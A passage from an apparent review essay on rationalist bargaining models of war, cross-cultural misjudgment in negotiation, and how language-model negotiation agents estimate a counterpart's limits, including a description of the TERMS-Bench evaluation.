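In the electricity sale, the seller knows that without a deal it can get 60 from a third country. In a military confrontation, failing to reach a deal may mean fighting, and the value of fighting depends on who would win. A state's own limit then depends on its beliefs about its opponent, so misjudging the opponent changes what the state will accept.

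*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes the bargaining range in such a dispute. States A and B are dividing something whose total value is 1. If they fight, A takes everything with probability *p*, and B takes everything otherwise. Fighting reduces A's payoff by *c*<sub>A</sub> and B's by *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is therefore worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A, which is the smallest share A will accept. B will let A have at most *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> and would fight rather than give more. Any share for A between those two figures leaves both states better off than war.

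This range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> wide, so a peaceful division always exists if the states agree about *p*. In Fearon's example, two parties can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them $31 to $69.

But each side may overestimate its own chances. If A believes it will win with probability *p* and B believes it will win with probability *r*, then A demands at least *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and B demands at least *r* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. No division satisfies both if

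*p* + *r* > 1 + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

With costs of $20 each, the range disappears when the two believed chances add up to more than 140%.

| Each side's believed chance of winning | Least each will accept | What A could receive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| 60% | $40 | $40 to $60 |
| 70% | $50 | Only $50 |
| 75% | $55 | No division works |
| 100% | $80 | No division works |

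Because war is costly, both sides can be moderately optimistic about winning and still have deals they prefer to fighting. If fighting cost only $5 each, the range of such deals would disappear as soon as each side put its chances above 55%. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of what is at stake, so a government that cares more about a territory has lower costs in the model. It therefore takes less error about who would win to prevent a deal when two governments both care intensely about Taiwan or a border province than when they are arguing over something minor.

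Fearon's example of such a disagreement is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought their army could almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own recently reformed army. States often hide such advantages because revealing them could spoil a first strike.

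War can also follow when both sides agree about who would win but one misjudges the other's resolve. Suppose A can seize part of a territory worth 100, leaving B to accept the loss or fight. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost A 20. War would cost B between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely. If A knows this range but not the exact cost, it does best by taking 60. B will fight if war would cost it less than 10, so A knowingly runs a 1 in 4 risk of war. If A mistakenly thinks the range is 10 to 50, it takes 65, believing the risk is 1 in 8 when it is actually 3 in 8.

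Asking B what it would fight over doesn't help, because B has good reason to say it would fight even if it wouldn't. In July 1914, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia.

A signal is more convincing if a less resolute state would hesitate to send it. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. Some of these are convincing because they increase the danger of war. A state may therefore run a real risk of fighting to correct the other side's belief about its resolve.

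### Can two rational sides both stay optimistic?

A state has reason to doubt its own chances if an opponent that knows its own army well is willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that rational states would make this inference and that mutual optimism therefore can't explain war between them.

They illustrate the argument with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. If Alice rolls a 4 and ignores Bob's choice, she would want to play, because a 4 beats three of the six possible rolls and loses to only two. But Bob won't agree to play if he rolls a 1, 2 or 3, so if he agrees, Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or 6. Bob reasons the same way, so a 5 is no longer good enough. Even a 6 can then only tie with another 6, which isn't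 worth the fee, so nobody plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result. War doesn't occur in equilibrium if it requires both states to choose to stand firm, if both know when it is about to happen, and if both start from the same prior (the probabilities they hold before anyone receives private information). The proof also covers some irrational states, such as those that ignore bad news.

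Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that this result comes from an unrealistic rule. In the games that Fey and Ramsay study, either side can impose a negotiated settlement, even on an opponent that would rather fight. For example, a settlement might give one state 80 and the other 20 when war is worth 25 to each. The second state prefers war, but the first can impose the settlement by choosing to negotiate. Slantchev and Tarar argue that peace terms in a real crisis must be at least as good as war for both sides.

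Slantchev and Tarar use a model much like the single offer for electricity. State S makes one offer to state D, which accepts it or goes to war. Suppose fighting costs each side 10 out of a prize of 100, and D wins 75% of the time if strong and 25% if weak. A strong D therefore accepts 65 or more and a weak D accepts 15 or more, but S doesn't know which it faces. S does best by offering 15 unless it thinks the chance of a strong D is above about 71%. War happens if S is confident enough that D is weak to offer 15, but D is strong, which they describe as optimism on both sides.

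Researchers disagree about whether to call this "mutual optimism". If S thinks there is a 70% chance that D is strong, S puts its own chance of winning at 40%, while a strong D puts its chance at 75%. The total is 115%, below the 120% at which the bargaining range would disappear. By their own estimates, both sides would prefer giving D between 65 and 70 to fighting. S offers 15 anyway, because the possible saving is worth the risk. Fey and Ramsay regard this gamble as a separate cause of war, while Slantchev and Tarar regard it as the way optimism leads to war.

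Fey and Ramsay also point out that D's refusal reveals its strength, so S would then want to reopen talks with a better offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer that S may still be too optimistic if D could have more than two levels of strength. In their example, D has a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning. After D refuses 15, S would offer 40, and the strongest D would refuse that too. If S could always stop a war by reopening talks, it would never have to concede anything.

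In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay later considered models in which either state can start a war alone, and found that mutual optimism is not always necessary or sufficient for war. Trade negotiations resemble these models more than the dice game, since either side can end a sale by refusing. The 2007 theorem therefore offers little reassurance about trade negotiations, even if both agents are perfectly rational.

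### Agents that start from different beliefs

The dice argument also depends on Alice and Bob starting from the same beliefs. Both know that the dice are fair, so Alice can treat Bob's willingness to play as evidence about his roll. If she thought Bob misunderstood the dice, she could dismiss his confidence as a mistake and keep playing. Fey and Ramsay write that this common prior "plays a critical role" in their analysis, and that war may be possible without it.

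Two AI agents trained on different data may lack a common prior. One may have learned from texts that describe a country's army as strong, and the other from texts that describe it as weak. Neither can list the documents behind its estimate, so they can't easily compare evidence and settle on the same estimate. The Chinese and American models in the opinion tests gave different answers about Taiwan before receiving any private information, although those answers were opinions about sovereignty, not estimates of military strength.

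Differences in training data could be described as private information rather than as different priors. An ideally rational agent would then take into account that the other model was trained on data it hasn't seen, and would move toward the other's estimate. Fey and Ramsay show that the two descriptions can be equivalent. For every game between rational players with different priors, they can construct a game with the same incentives between players who share a prior but process information imperfectly. The practical question is whether an agent lowers its estimate of its own chances when the other side stands firm, and an experimenter can check that directly.

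### Why agents may wait before agreeing

A wrong belief can also postpone a deal. Suppose the buyer can make a second offer after the seller refuses 50. The refusal might mean that the seller's limit is above 50, but a seller with a limit of 40 might also refuse if it expected a better offer next week, so the buyer can't infer the limit from the refusal alone.

Delay can provide better evidence of a bargainer's limit. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Cramton (1984) constructed an equilibrium in which bargainers with more to gain settle sooner, because they lose more with each day of delay. A buyer with a limit of 100 loses more by waiting than one with a limit of 75, so holding out for a month makes a claimed limit of 75 more credible. Cramton also found that more uncertainty about preferences leads to larger losses.

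Delay can occur even if both sides know each other's limits. Suppose two agents know that the surplus is 40. If they haven't agreed by the last day, one of them will make a final offer and take the whole surplus. Each believes it has a 75% chance of being that agent, so each expects to gain 30 by waiting. Together they expect 60, so no price today can give both of them as much as they expect from waiting. Unless waiting would shrink those gains by at least a third, they won't settle before the last day. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2011) reviews models with this result, which matches the common observation that negotiators settle just before a deadline.

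*Bargaining without Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) proved that two sides who will remain optimistic for long enough agree immediately, so more optimism doesn't always mean more delay. A seller who waits to make tomorrow's offer will face a buyer who still expects to do well the day after and therefore insists on a good price, so the seller gains little by waiting. In this model, the two sides are optimistic about who will make future offers, and neither has an outside option. Fearon's states are instead optimistic about what happens if talks fail, so their optimism can remove the bargaining range.

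The longest delays arise when optimists expect the other side to learn. In *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004), each party expects events to soon convince the other that its position is weak, so each waits. Someone who knew their beliefs could calculate the settlement date at the start. If learning is slow enough, they agree at once, because waiting to persuade isn't worth the delay. But at any speed of learning, parties who are patient enough can wait an arbitrarily long time.

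Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, found a similar pattern in a model of lawsuits. When both litigants are optimistic about the judge's decision, they settle as soon as public information about the case arrives. Without such information, they may settle immediately or wait until close to a deadline.

AI agents can exchange hundreds of offers in the time diplomats need for one, which might shorten some of these delays. In *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, Ortner (2012) studied optimistic parties dividing a surplus whose size changes randomly. The losses from delay disappeared when the parties could make offers arbitrarily often. But faster messages won't help much if both agents are waiting for next month's fuel prices to prove them right.

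Second-order beliefs can cause delay too. Friedenberg (2019), in *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*, showed that rational bargainers may delay even with no uncertainty about payoffs, because they are unsure how the other side will respond to a surprise move. For example, a buyer's agent that knows the seller's limit might be ready to pay 80 today but fear that offering it this early would convince the seller that 90 is possible. So it waits and offers 80 next month, as both sides expected. In a supplement to the paper, Friedenberg points out that parties in long relationships can sometimes learn each other's preferences, so private information doesn't easily explain why their talks fail. Two governments' agents might likewise disclose their limits and still delay.

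A party may also wait because it thinks the other might give in. Economists model this by assuming that some bargainers are obstinate and will accept only certain offers. Flexible bargainers may then delay in the hope of a concession. Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, credits Abreu and Gul (2000) with studying this kind of bargaining without a deadline.

Suppose the buyer insists on 70 and the seller on 90. The side that gives in gains 10, and the other gains 30. If the seller gives in, the buyer gains an extra 20, so if another day costs the buyer 1, waiting is worthwhile as long as the seller has at least a 5% chance of giving in that day. A flexible seller can therefore gain by seeming obstinate. The longer it holds out, the more likely a flexible buyer is to believe that it will never move, and eventually the buyer gives in.

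The seller that wouldn't give up the battlefield substation was obstinate in this sense. A buyer that didn't know the seller's country well might not be able to tell an obstinate seller from one that was only pretending to be. It might then waste months waiting for a seller that would never concede, or give in early to one that was about to concede.

An agent can also seem obstinate because it is following a fixed rule. In Wittbrodt's model, which has no obstinate types, one side can't tell how close the deadline is. This could represent a committee with a fixed mandate about what to accept. An AI agent whose prompt gives acceptance rules but not the number of rounds left would be in a similar position. Such an agent can credibly refuse a last-minute ultimatum because it doesn't know that this is the last minute. In one equilibrium of the model, a seller choosing between prices of 90 and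 70 keeps asking for 90 until the final round, and the buyer accepts 90 with probability 1/3 each time. The buyer's rigidity gives it bargaining power, but the deal can fail because the seller only sometimes drops to 70 at the end.

### What to expect from value-divergent agents

In these models, whether agents with different values reach fewer deals depends on the direction of their errors. An agent that expected Western governments to be more agreeable than they are, as the models tested by Choi and colleagues did, would tend to demand too much from them and lose deals. An agent with the opposite bias would reach agreement often, but on poor terms.

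Whether a deal is possible can also depend on which model represents which side. Suppose model X believes that country A would win a war with B 80% of the time, and model Y believes that B would win 65% of the time. As before, fighting costs each side 20 out of 100. If X represents A and Y represents B, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 145%, and no division satisfies both. If the models swap sides, X gives B a 20% chance and Y gives A a 35% chance. The total is now only 55%, and both sides would accept any division that gives A between 15 and 100.

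Governments would probably choose the worse arrangement, because a ministry is more likely to use a model from its own country. If each side's model overrates its home country's strength, the two errors add up. An experiment that assigned models to sides at random might find little average difference between mixed and matched pairs, even if the pairs governments would use often failed to reach a deal.

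Two copies of one model would be safer if they estimated each country's chances the same way whichever side they represented. If both gave A an 80% chance of winning, B's agent would give its own side 20%, and the two sides' estimates of their own chances would add up to 100%. They could settle peacefully even if A's true chance was 50%, but the terms would unfairly favour A. This protection disappears if telling the model to represent a country also makes it more optimistic about that country's chances.

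We can't use this theory to determine how large the errors of real AI agents are or predict how a particular negotiation will end. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Experimenters therefore need to repeat the same negotiation many times.

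Researchers also need to record what each agent believes, because bargaining models assume that agents act sensibly on their beliefs, and a language model may not. If a buyer's agent says that the seller's limit is between 40 and 80, the bargaining formula implies an offer of 70. If the agent offers 50 and loses the deal, correcting its belief about the seller won't help, because the belief was reasonable and the agent ignored it when choosing its offer.

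## How people from different cultures misread each other in negotiation

The bargaining models take each side's beliefs about the other as given and mostly don't explain how those beliefs form. Psychologists have studied this by having people from different countries negotiate with each other, usually in role-plays for points or small cash prizes. Most of these experiments measured joint results, and some also measured how well negotiators understood each other's priorities. Direct evidence about reservation points is scarcer. Nearly all the negotiators were people, so the findings suggest what to look for in AI agents but don't show that AI agents behave the same way.

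### Deals that leave something on the table

When price is the only issue, misjudging the other side either prevents a deal or changes the price. When a contract covers several issues, misjudgment can also lead both sides to sign a deal that is worse for each of them than another they could have reached. Suppose the electricity contract must settle who gets power first in a winter shortage and when deliveries start. Winter priority is worth 30 to the buyer and 10 to the seller. The start date is worth 10 to the buyer and 30 to the seller. If they compromise halfway on both, each gets 20, for a total of 40. If the buyer takes winter priority and the seller chooses the start date, each gets 30, for a total of 60. Researchers call the two sides' combined total the joint gain.

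Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, compared joint gains in 30 mixed pairs (one American and one Japanese negotiator), 47 American pairs and 18 Japanese pairs. The mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains than either the American or the Japanese pairs. Differences in skill can't easily explain this, because if negotiators from one country were better at finding joint gains, the mixed pairs should have landed between the other two groups.

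Brett and Okumura also found that negotiators in mixed pairs knew less about the other side's priorities and were worse at recognising the value of a compatible issue, meaning one on which both sides want the same thing. For example, both governments might want the electricity meter on the seller's side of the border. If each assumes that the other wants the opposite, one may give something up for a concession that the other would have made anyway.

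Even when information about priorities was available, the mixed pairs used it less to increase their joint gains, so better information might not have closed the whole gap. Brett and Okumura's results fit both of the explanations that *"Fixed pie" a la mode* (1995) describes for why negotiators assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. One is that they reason well from incomplete or faulty information, and the other is that they have good information and process it badly.

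Imai and Gelfand (2010), in *The culturally intelligent negotiator*, report that other researchers have found the same disadvantage in several samples. They call the result robust, but they give reasons for it that don't involve wrong beliefs. People tend to cooperate less with members of other groups, and anxiety, which is common in meetings between cultures, can make their thinking less flexible. A seller might know exactly how much the buyer wants winter priority and still refuse to trade it to a foreigner. Lower joint gains alone therefore don't show that either side misjudged the other. Brett and Okumura's measure of understanding is better evidence, but at least one side of a mixed pair usually has to negotiate in a foreign language, which could reduce understanding whatever the two cultures are.

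### Stating priorities and implying them

Negotiators from different cultures can misunderstand each other's priorities because they reveal those priorities in different ways. Adair, Okumura and Brett (2001), in *Negotiation behavior when cultures collide*, coded transcripts of Japanese and American managers bargaining over several issues, both within and across cultures. According to Imai and Gelfand's summary, the Americans tended to state which issues mattered most to them, while the Japanese negotiators implied it through offers covering several issues at once.

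In the electricity talks, a direct negotiator would just say that winter priority matters more than the start date. An indirect one might make these offers in turn:

| Offer | Price | Winter priority | Deliveries start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | Buyer | March |
| 2 | 75 | Buyer | June |
| 3 | 77 | Buyer | September |

The buyer has moved on the date twice and on the price once, but never on winter priority. A seller could work out what the buyer cares about by comparing the three offers, but one that expects priorities to be stated may judge each offer separately, reject all three because the price is too low, and conclude that the buyer hasn't said what it wants. The buyer may think it has made its position obvious. If so, the two also have mistaken second-order beliefs, because the buyer thinks the seller knows its priorities when the seller has missed them.

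The American managers exchanged information directly whether their counterpart was American or Japanese, so any adjustment in the mixed pairs had to come from the Japanese managers.

The two methods can work together. Imai and Gelfand analysed transcripts of negotiations between Americans and East Asians and counted how often certain useful messages directly followed one another: statements of priorities, questions about priorities, and multi-issue offers. Pairs who replied to one kind of message with a different kind, such as a multi-issue offer after a stated priority, earned more together (the correlation was 0.55). Pairs who replied with the same kind also did better. Each type of exchange made up only about 2% of turns, so even one or two more may have been enough to distinguish the better pairs. But the study didn't vary these exchanges experimentally, and pairs who were already getting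 on well may have had more of them.

### Anger as a sign of a limit

Negotiators also have to judge how firm the other side is, and anger is one of the signals they use. In deal-making, an angry reply often suggests that someone has reached their limit and tends to draw concessions, according to earlier research summarized in *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025). Most of the experiments behind this finding used Western participants.

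Experiments at a university in the western United States compared how students of European American and East Asian background respond to anger. In one, 155 students each played a seller of mobile phones and negotiated over price, warranty and the length of a service contract. They thought the buyer was another student, but it was a computer program that made everyone the same series of offers. For some students, the program added angry remarks after the first, third and fifth rounds, such as a complaint that the seller's offer had made the buyer really angry.

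The European American students conceded more to the angry buyer than to the calm one, and the students of East Asian background conceded less. The two groups rated the buyer as equally angry, so the difference didn't come from failing to recognise the emotion. The person who gets angry is the one who risks mispredicting the other's reaction. An American seller might lose their temper to show that 90 really is the lowest price they will take and expect the buyer to give ground. A Japanese buyer might recognise the anger and become less willing to move. If the seller takes this as proof that the buyer can't pay 90, they misjudge the buyer's limit as well.

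A follow-up with 182 students tested whether norms about anger caused the difference. The researchers told some students that most people express anger in negotiations and that doing so was acceptable in the study. The East Asian students then conceded as much to the angry buyer as the European Americans did. The researchers told others that expressing anger was unacceptable, and the European Americans then conceded as little as the East Asians. Since a short instruction removed the difference, it seems to reflect local norms of conduct more than a fixed trait.

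These experiments used students, and the program's messages gave no hint of the buyer's culture. They show how people from two backgrounds respond to an angry stranger, but not what happens when those people negotiate with each other. The sender's culture may also matter. *Not all anger is created equal* examines this, starting from the stereotype that East Asians show little emotion and European Americans show a lot. Someone who believes the stereotype could take one angry sentence from a Japanese negotiator as a sign of a hard limit and dismiss the same sentence from an American as ordinary bluster.

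### A dispute over a basketball shirt

In a dispute, where something has already gone wrong, anger is more likely to cause escalation. Hale and colleagues built a collection of such conversations with 4,061 paid participants from more than 75 countries. One person played a buyer who had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and claimed to have received the wrong one. The other played a seller who insisted that the jersey was correct and all sales were final. The researchers told both players that they had posted negative reviews of each other, and gave them different versions of the facts.

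Before the chat, each participant divided 100 points among four goals: the refund, getting the other side to drop its review, their own review, and an apology. The points determined a bonus of up to $3, and a failed negotiation paid $0.70. Choosing their own priorities let participants' values differ naturally, which most experiments prevent by assigning a fixed table of points.

About 18% of the disputes between two people ended with one side walking away, compared with 3.5% in a similar collection of deal-making chats. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers. They became angrier still in the talks that failed, where sellers responded with anger, and calmed down in the talks that succeeded, where sellers did not.

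Negotiations can fail even when the two sides disagree about little by the end. In one failed conversation, the buyer was sure the website had promised a Kobe Bryant jersey, and the seller was sure it had not. When the seller told the buyer to look at the site, the buyer accused the seller of changing it after the purchase. Their last proposals both involved no refund and no apologies, but the buyer wanted both reviews to stay up and the seller wanted both taken down, and the talks failed. Players in Fey and Ramsay's dice game treat each other's confidence as evidence, but this buyer and seller treated it as proof of dishonesty, so neither became less certain.

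The collection also contains the kind of measurement that a study of misprediction needs. After the dispute, participants ranked how important they thought each issue had been to their partner, and researchers can compare those guesses with the points the partner actually assigned. Hale and colleagues also calculate how much room each pair had for a trade:

potential for joint gain = 1 − (**x** · **y**)/(‖**x**‖ ‖**y**‖)

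Here **x** and **y** are the two sides' lists of points. The result is 0 if both sides weigh the issues in the same proportions and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. If people from different cultures understand each other less well, mixed pairs should guess worse and realise less of this potential. The data include 1,315 pairs from the same country and 341 mixed pairs, about eleven times as many mixed pairs as Brett and Okumura had. Hale and colleagues mainly analysed emotion, so this comparison would be a useful next step.

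They did test whether emotions predict people's feelings about the result in the same way across cultures. They had the language model GPT-4o rate the emotions in each message. Then they fitted a statistical model to half of the disputes between Americans and used it to predict how participants in other disputes felt about the outcome, themselves, the process and their partner. The table gives the average share of the variation in these feelings that the statistical model explained.

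| Country | Same-country pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| Canada | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| Mexico | 13.7% | 17.0% |
| South Africa | 4.7% | 15.7% |

A rule learned from Americans worked nearly as well for Canadians and barely worked for pairs of South Africans. Hale and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-4o misjudged the emotions in South African messages or whether the same emotions went with different feelings there. An AI negotiator that learned from American conversations might see anger that isn't there, or recognise real anger and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

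The collection provides little evidence about East Asia, where most of the earlier experiments looked for differences. Of its 1,315 matched pairs, 826 are American, whereas a balanced comparison would need half to come from outside the United States. Hale and colleagues count 13 countries separately, none of them in East Asia. The collection also covers a single invented dispute between anonymous strangers with a few dollars at stake.

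### An error that people make with everyone

Some misjudgments are unrelated to culture. In *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*, Larrick and Wu (2007) found across three studies that negotiators consistently underestimate the bargaining range. They also overestimate their own share of the surplus, because they think there was less to divide.

Larrick and Wu attribute this to what negotiators can learn from each other's replies. Suppose many sellers, each with a limit of 60, face buyers with a limit of 100. Half the sellers guess that the buyer's limit is 80 and half guess 120, so the average guess is correct.

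Suppose buyers will pay at most 100, and half the sellers guess that this limit is 120 while the other half guess 80. The sellers who guessed 120 ask for 115, then 105, and the buyers refuse both. By the time these sellers reach a price the buyers accept, they have learned that the limit is about 100. The sellers who guessed 80 ask for 78, and the buyers accept. These sellers never learn that they could have asked for more, so they still think the limit is 80. The average belief is now about 90, even though the sellers as a group started with no bias. If the lowest price a seller would take is 60, a seller who got 78 also thinks it took 18 of a surplus of 20, when it took 18 of 40.

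The Program on Negotiation's *A Worse Deal than You Think?* illustrates the finding with a car sale in which the seller, Jill, would have accepted $150 less. Her buyer probably didn't know that, or he would have held out for the lower price. Larrick and Wu suggest that negotiators who always think they are getting 70% of the surplus will rarely examine their own skills. They add that a long business relationship may benefit if both sides believe they did very well.

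Experience doesn't easily correct this error, because a successful deal seems to confirm the negotiator's estimate. The error also means that an underestimate of a foreign counterpart's limit is evidence of cultural misunderstanding only if it is larger than the same negotiator's underestimate of a compatriot's limit.

Culture could still make the error worse. If sellers know less about foreign buyers, their first guesses about those buyers' limits may vary more widely. Suppose half guess 70 and half guess 130, which again averages 100. The sellers who guessed high lower their estimates to 100 and the others stay at 70, so the average falls to 85. Uncertainty would then lead sellers to systematically underestimate foreign buyers' limits, even without any prejudice against them. This extends Larrick and Wu's explanation to a case that would need its own experiment. It also assumes several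 rounds of offers, since sellers who guessed 130 need time to revise their estimates.

Another possibility is that people in some cultures judge all counterparts less accurately, including their compatriots. In *Culture and Negotiator Cognition*, Gelfand and Christakopoulou (1999) studied negotiators' accuracy in the United States, an individualistic culture, and Greece, a collectivistic one. Accuracy might differ because people who give more weight to the group's goals should pay more attention to what the other side wants. But a general difference in accuracy between countries wouldn't by itself explain why Brett and Okumura's mixed pairs did worse than both kinds of matched pair.

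### Does cultural intelligence help?

Imai and Gelfand tested whether people with more cultural intelligence, the ability to adapt to unfamiliar cultural settings, are better suited to negotiating across cultures. Students first rated their own cultural intelligence on a 20-item questionnaire. At least a week later, they worked in pairs of one American and one East Asian who had been in the United States for less than five years. Each pair had 20 minutes to negotiate the opening hours, renovation costs, floor space, temperature and opening date of a market shared by a wine shop and a grocery shop. The main analysis covered 62 pairs.

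Negotiators in pairs with higher cultural intelligence more often answered one useful kind of message with another useful kind. Intelligence test scores, emotional intelligence, personality and time spent abroad did not predict these exchanges. The lower cultural intelligence score in each pair mattered more than the higher one. Even a skilled negotiator can't make progress by asking repeatedly about priorities if the other person doesn't answer.

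The questionnaire items about enjoying contact with other cultures and feeling confident about it accounted for the result. Self-rated knowledge of foreign customs and conventions had almost no separate effect.

Imai and Gelfand recommend selecting managers and diplomats for cultural intelligence, but their data support this only weakly. Cultural intelligence predicted the useful exchanges, and those exchanges predicted joint profit. Yet a pair's cultural intelligence had almost no direct correlation with its joint profit (−0.04), while intelligence test scores had a correlation of 0.30. A company that selected negotiators by this questionnaire might get more useful exchanges without higher joint profit. Because every pair was culturally mixed, the study also can't show whether cultural intelligence helps only in negotiations with foreigners or in all negotiations.

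Most experiments on mixed pairs have involved Americans and East Asians, as Imai and Gelfand acknowledge. *Cultural Contingencies of Mediation* (Salmon, 2012) is an exception. It examined which mediation tactics suited which disputants in an experiment where 110 people from the United States and Turkey negotiated a community dispute.

### How much does nationality predict?

Since Geert Hofstede's *Culture's Consequences* (1980), psychologists have often used national scores on values such as individualism to explain how people behave. *Culture and Negotiation*, a review chapter, argues that national borders are a sensible way to divide people into cultures, because a country's social, political and economic institutions both reflect and shape its values. This is a reason to expect national averages to differ, but it doesn't show that those averages help predict how an individual negotiator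 will behave.

Values have been only weakly related to negotiation results, even for averages. *Culture and Joint Gains in Negotiation* (Brett, Adair and colleagues, 1998) studied negotiators from France, Russia, Japan, Hong Kong, Brazil and the United States, and measured five values and norms. *Culture and negotiation strategy* (Adair, Brett and colleagues) later reported that only norms about sharing information were directly related to joint gains. So what people consider normal in a negotiation may be a better guide to results than their broader values. An agent would probably learn more from how a Russian counterpart expected to exchange information than from Russia's score for individualism.

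*Negotiation* (2000), a review of psychological research, concludes that demographic characteristics and personality typically explain little of how negotiators behave, despite hundreds of studies. The situation can change the effect of culture. In *Toward a Culture-by-Context Perspective on Negotiation*, Gelfand, Brett and colleagues note that American teams outperform Americans who negotiate alone, and test whether the same holds in Taiwan. They expected teamwork to strengthen whichever norms are already prominent in a culture. If they are right, results from individuals may not apply to a delegation from the same country.

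Classifying countries is difficult too. Hale and colleagues started from a theory that distinguishes cultures of dignity, where self-worth is internal, from cultures of honour, where people must defend it, and cultures of face, where it depends on others but retaliation damages it further. They then used participants' answers about self-worth to sort countries into five groups. Poland was grouped with Greece, Mexico and Turkey, while Sweden, represented by about a dozen people, formed a group by itself.

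Some widely repeated claims also have little evidence behind them. *Looking inside Japanese-Japanese Intracultural Business Negotiation* (Baber) traces later writing on Japanese negotiators to data from the 1990s or earlier. A frequently cited book from 1988 offers three anecdotes and no empirical data on the subject. Japanese managers negotiating today may have little in common with those described in these sources. Newer collections cover more countries. For example, *Finding Potential Speed Bumps and Pitfalls* (Graham, Mahdavi and Fatehi-Rad, 2020) analyses data on twenty cultural groups.

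Much of this literature also doesn't test whether negotiators mispredict each other. Imai and Gelfand complain that most studies compare how people negotiate within their own cultures. If French pairs and Russian pairs bargain differently, a French negotiator won't necessarily misjudge a Russian one, because the French negotiator may already expect the difference and allow for it.

### What language models might have learned from people

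Language models may have picked up some of these habits from human text, and some seem more likely to carry over than others.

The error that Larrick and Wu describe doesn't depend on human psychology, because any negotiator that learns only from the other side's replies will find out when its demands are too high but not when they are too low. An AI agent that keeps notes from one negotiation to the next could therefore underestimate how much its counterparts would concede, and so could a company that adjusts its agent's instructions based on completed deals. An agent that starts each negotiation afresh wouldn't build up this bias, although it might have learned it from human accounts of past deals.

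Differences in how people reveal their priorities could also carry over to AI negotiators, since people reveal them through words and offers. A model that has mostly read negotiations in which people state their priorities may miss those shown only by the pattern in a series of package offers. But a model can compare twenty offers without getting tired or losing track, so it might find the pattern more easily than a person would.

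A model's response to anger is harder to predict. It could concede because people in its training text often did, or harden its position because its instructions describe a government that does not tolerate threats. The students changed their behaviour after a short statement about what was acceptable, and a line in a system prompt might have a similar effect on a model. Models have no obvious equivalent of the anxiety and group loyalty that make people less cooperative with foreigners, though they could imitate them.

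In Hale and colleagues' collection, participants argued with GPT-4 when no human partner was available, which happened 749 times. Researchers could start by comparing how well people guessed GPT-4's priorities with how well they guessed other people's, although GPT-4 is now an old model.

A direct test would give two agents different priorities and have one state its priorities while the other only implied them through its offers. The researchers would ask each agent to rank the other's priorities before and after the talks and to estimate the other's limit. They would then compare these mixed pairs with pairs in which both agents stated their priorities and pairs in which both only implied them. If the mixed pairs ranked the priorities correctly but still settled for a deal worth 40 when one worth 60 was available, the loss would come from how they used the information.

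## How well language models estimate the other side's limit

When two language models negotiate badly, it is hard to tell why, because a poor price could come from one agent's misjudgment or the other's refusal to concede. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by replacing one side with a program whose rules they wrote. Their test, TERMS-Bench, also records each model's beliefs about the program in every round.

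### A counterpart with known rules

In TERMS-Bench, a language model bargains with a program over a single price for up to ten rounds, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. The program has a hidden limit, urgency (between 0 and 1) and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Urgency and stance affect how readily it concedes, so together they roughly correspond to resolve.

The program never accepts an offer worse than its limit. It may also refuse an offer it could accept, though this is less likely if its urgency is high or the last round is near. When it makes a counteroffer, it moves its price part of the way toward its limit. If the buyer hasn't conceded anything, a neutral seller moves 12% of the way with no urgency and 40% with maximum urgency, apart from some random variation.

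This makes the limit hard to infer. The table shows what two such sellers would ask if the buyer kept the same offer and there were no random variation.

| Ask | Limit 60, no urgency | Limit 81, maximum urgency |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Second | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Third | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| Fourth | 80.4 | 82.9 |

Both sellers make the same first price cut, although one would go as low as 60 and the other only to 81. An agent that tracks the asks can gradually tell them apart. It also has firmer evidence, because the program never asks for a price worse than its own limit and walks away only if the model's latest offer was beyond that limit.

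The program also sends messages. After setting its price, it generates cues about its mood and whether it is conceding, holding firm or applying pressure. GPT-5.2 turns those cues into sentences but can't change the price. Zhang and colleagues created six types of counterpart this way, including two whose messages reflect their true stance, two that stay noncommittal whatever their stance, and one that is hostile.

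Each of 13 models negotiated the same 1,800 cases, 100 for each combination of the six types and three situations. The first situation had a bargaining range, the second had a range and a counterpart who was more urgent than usual, and the third had no price that could satisfy both sides.

### Scoring what a model believes

In every round, the model estimates the counterpart's limit and urgency and gives a probability for each stance. Zhang and colleagues calculate three errors from these answers:

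- The limit error is the distance between the estimated and true limits, divided by the width of the range of prices the rules allow.
- The urgency error is the distance between the estimated and true urgency.
- The stance error is half the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 for the real stance and 0 for the other two.

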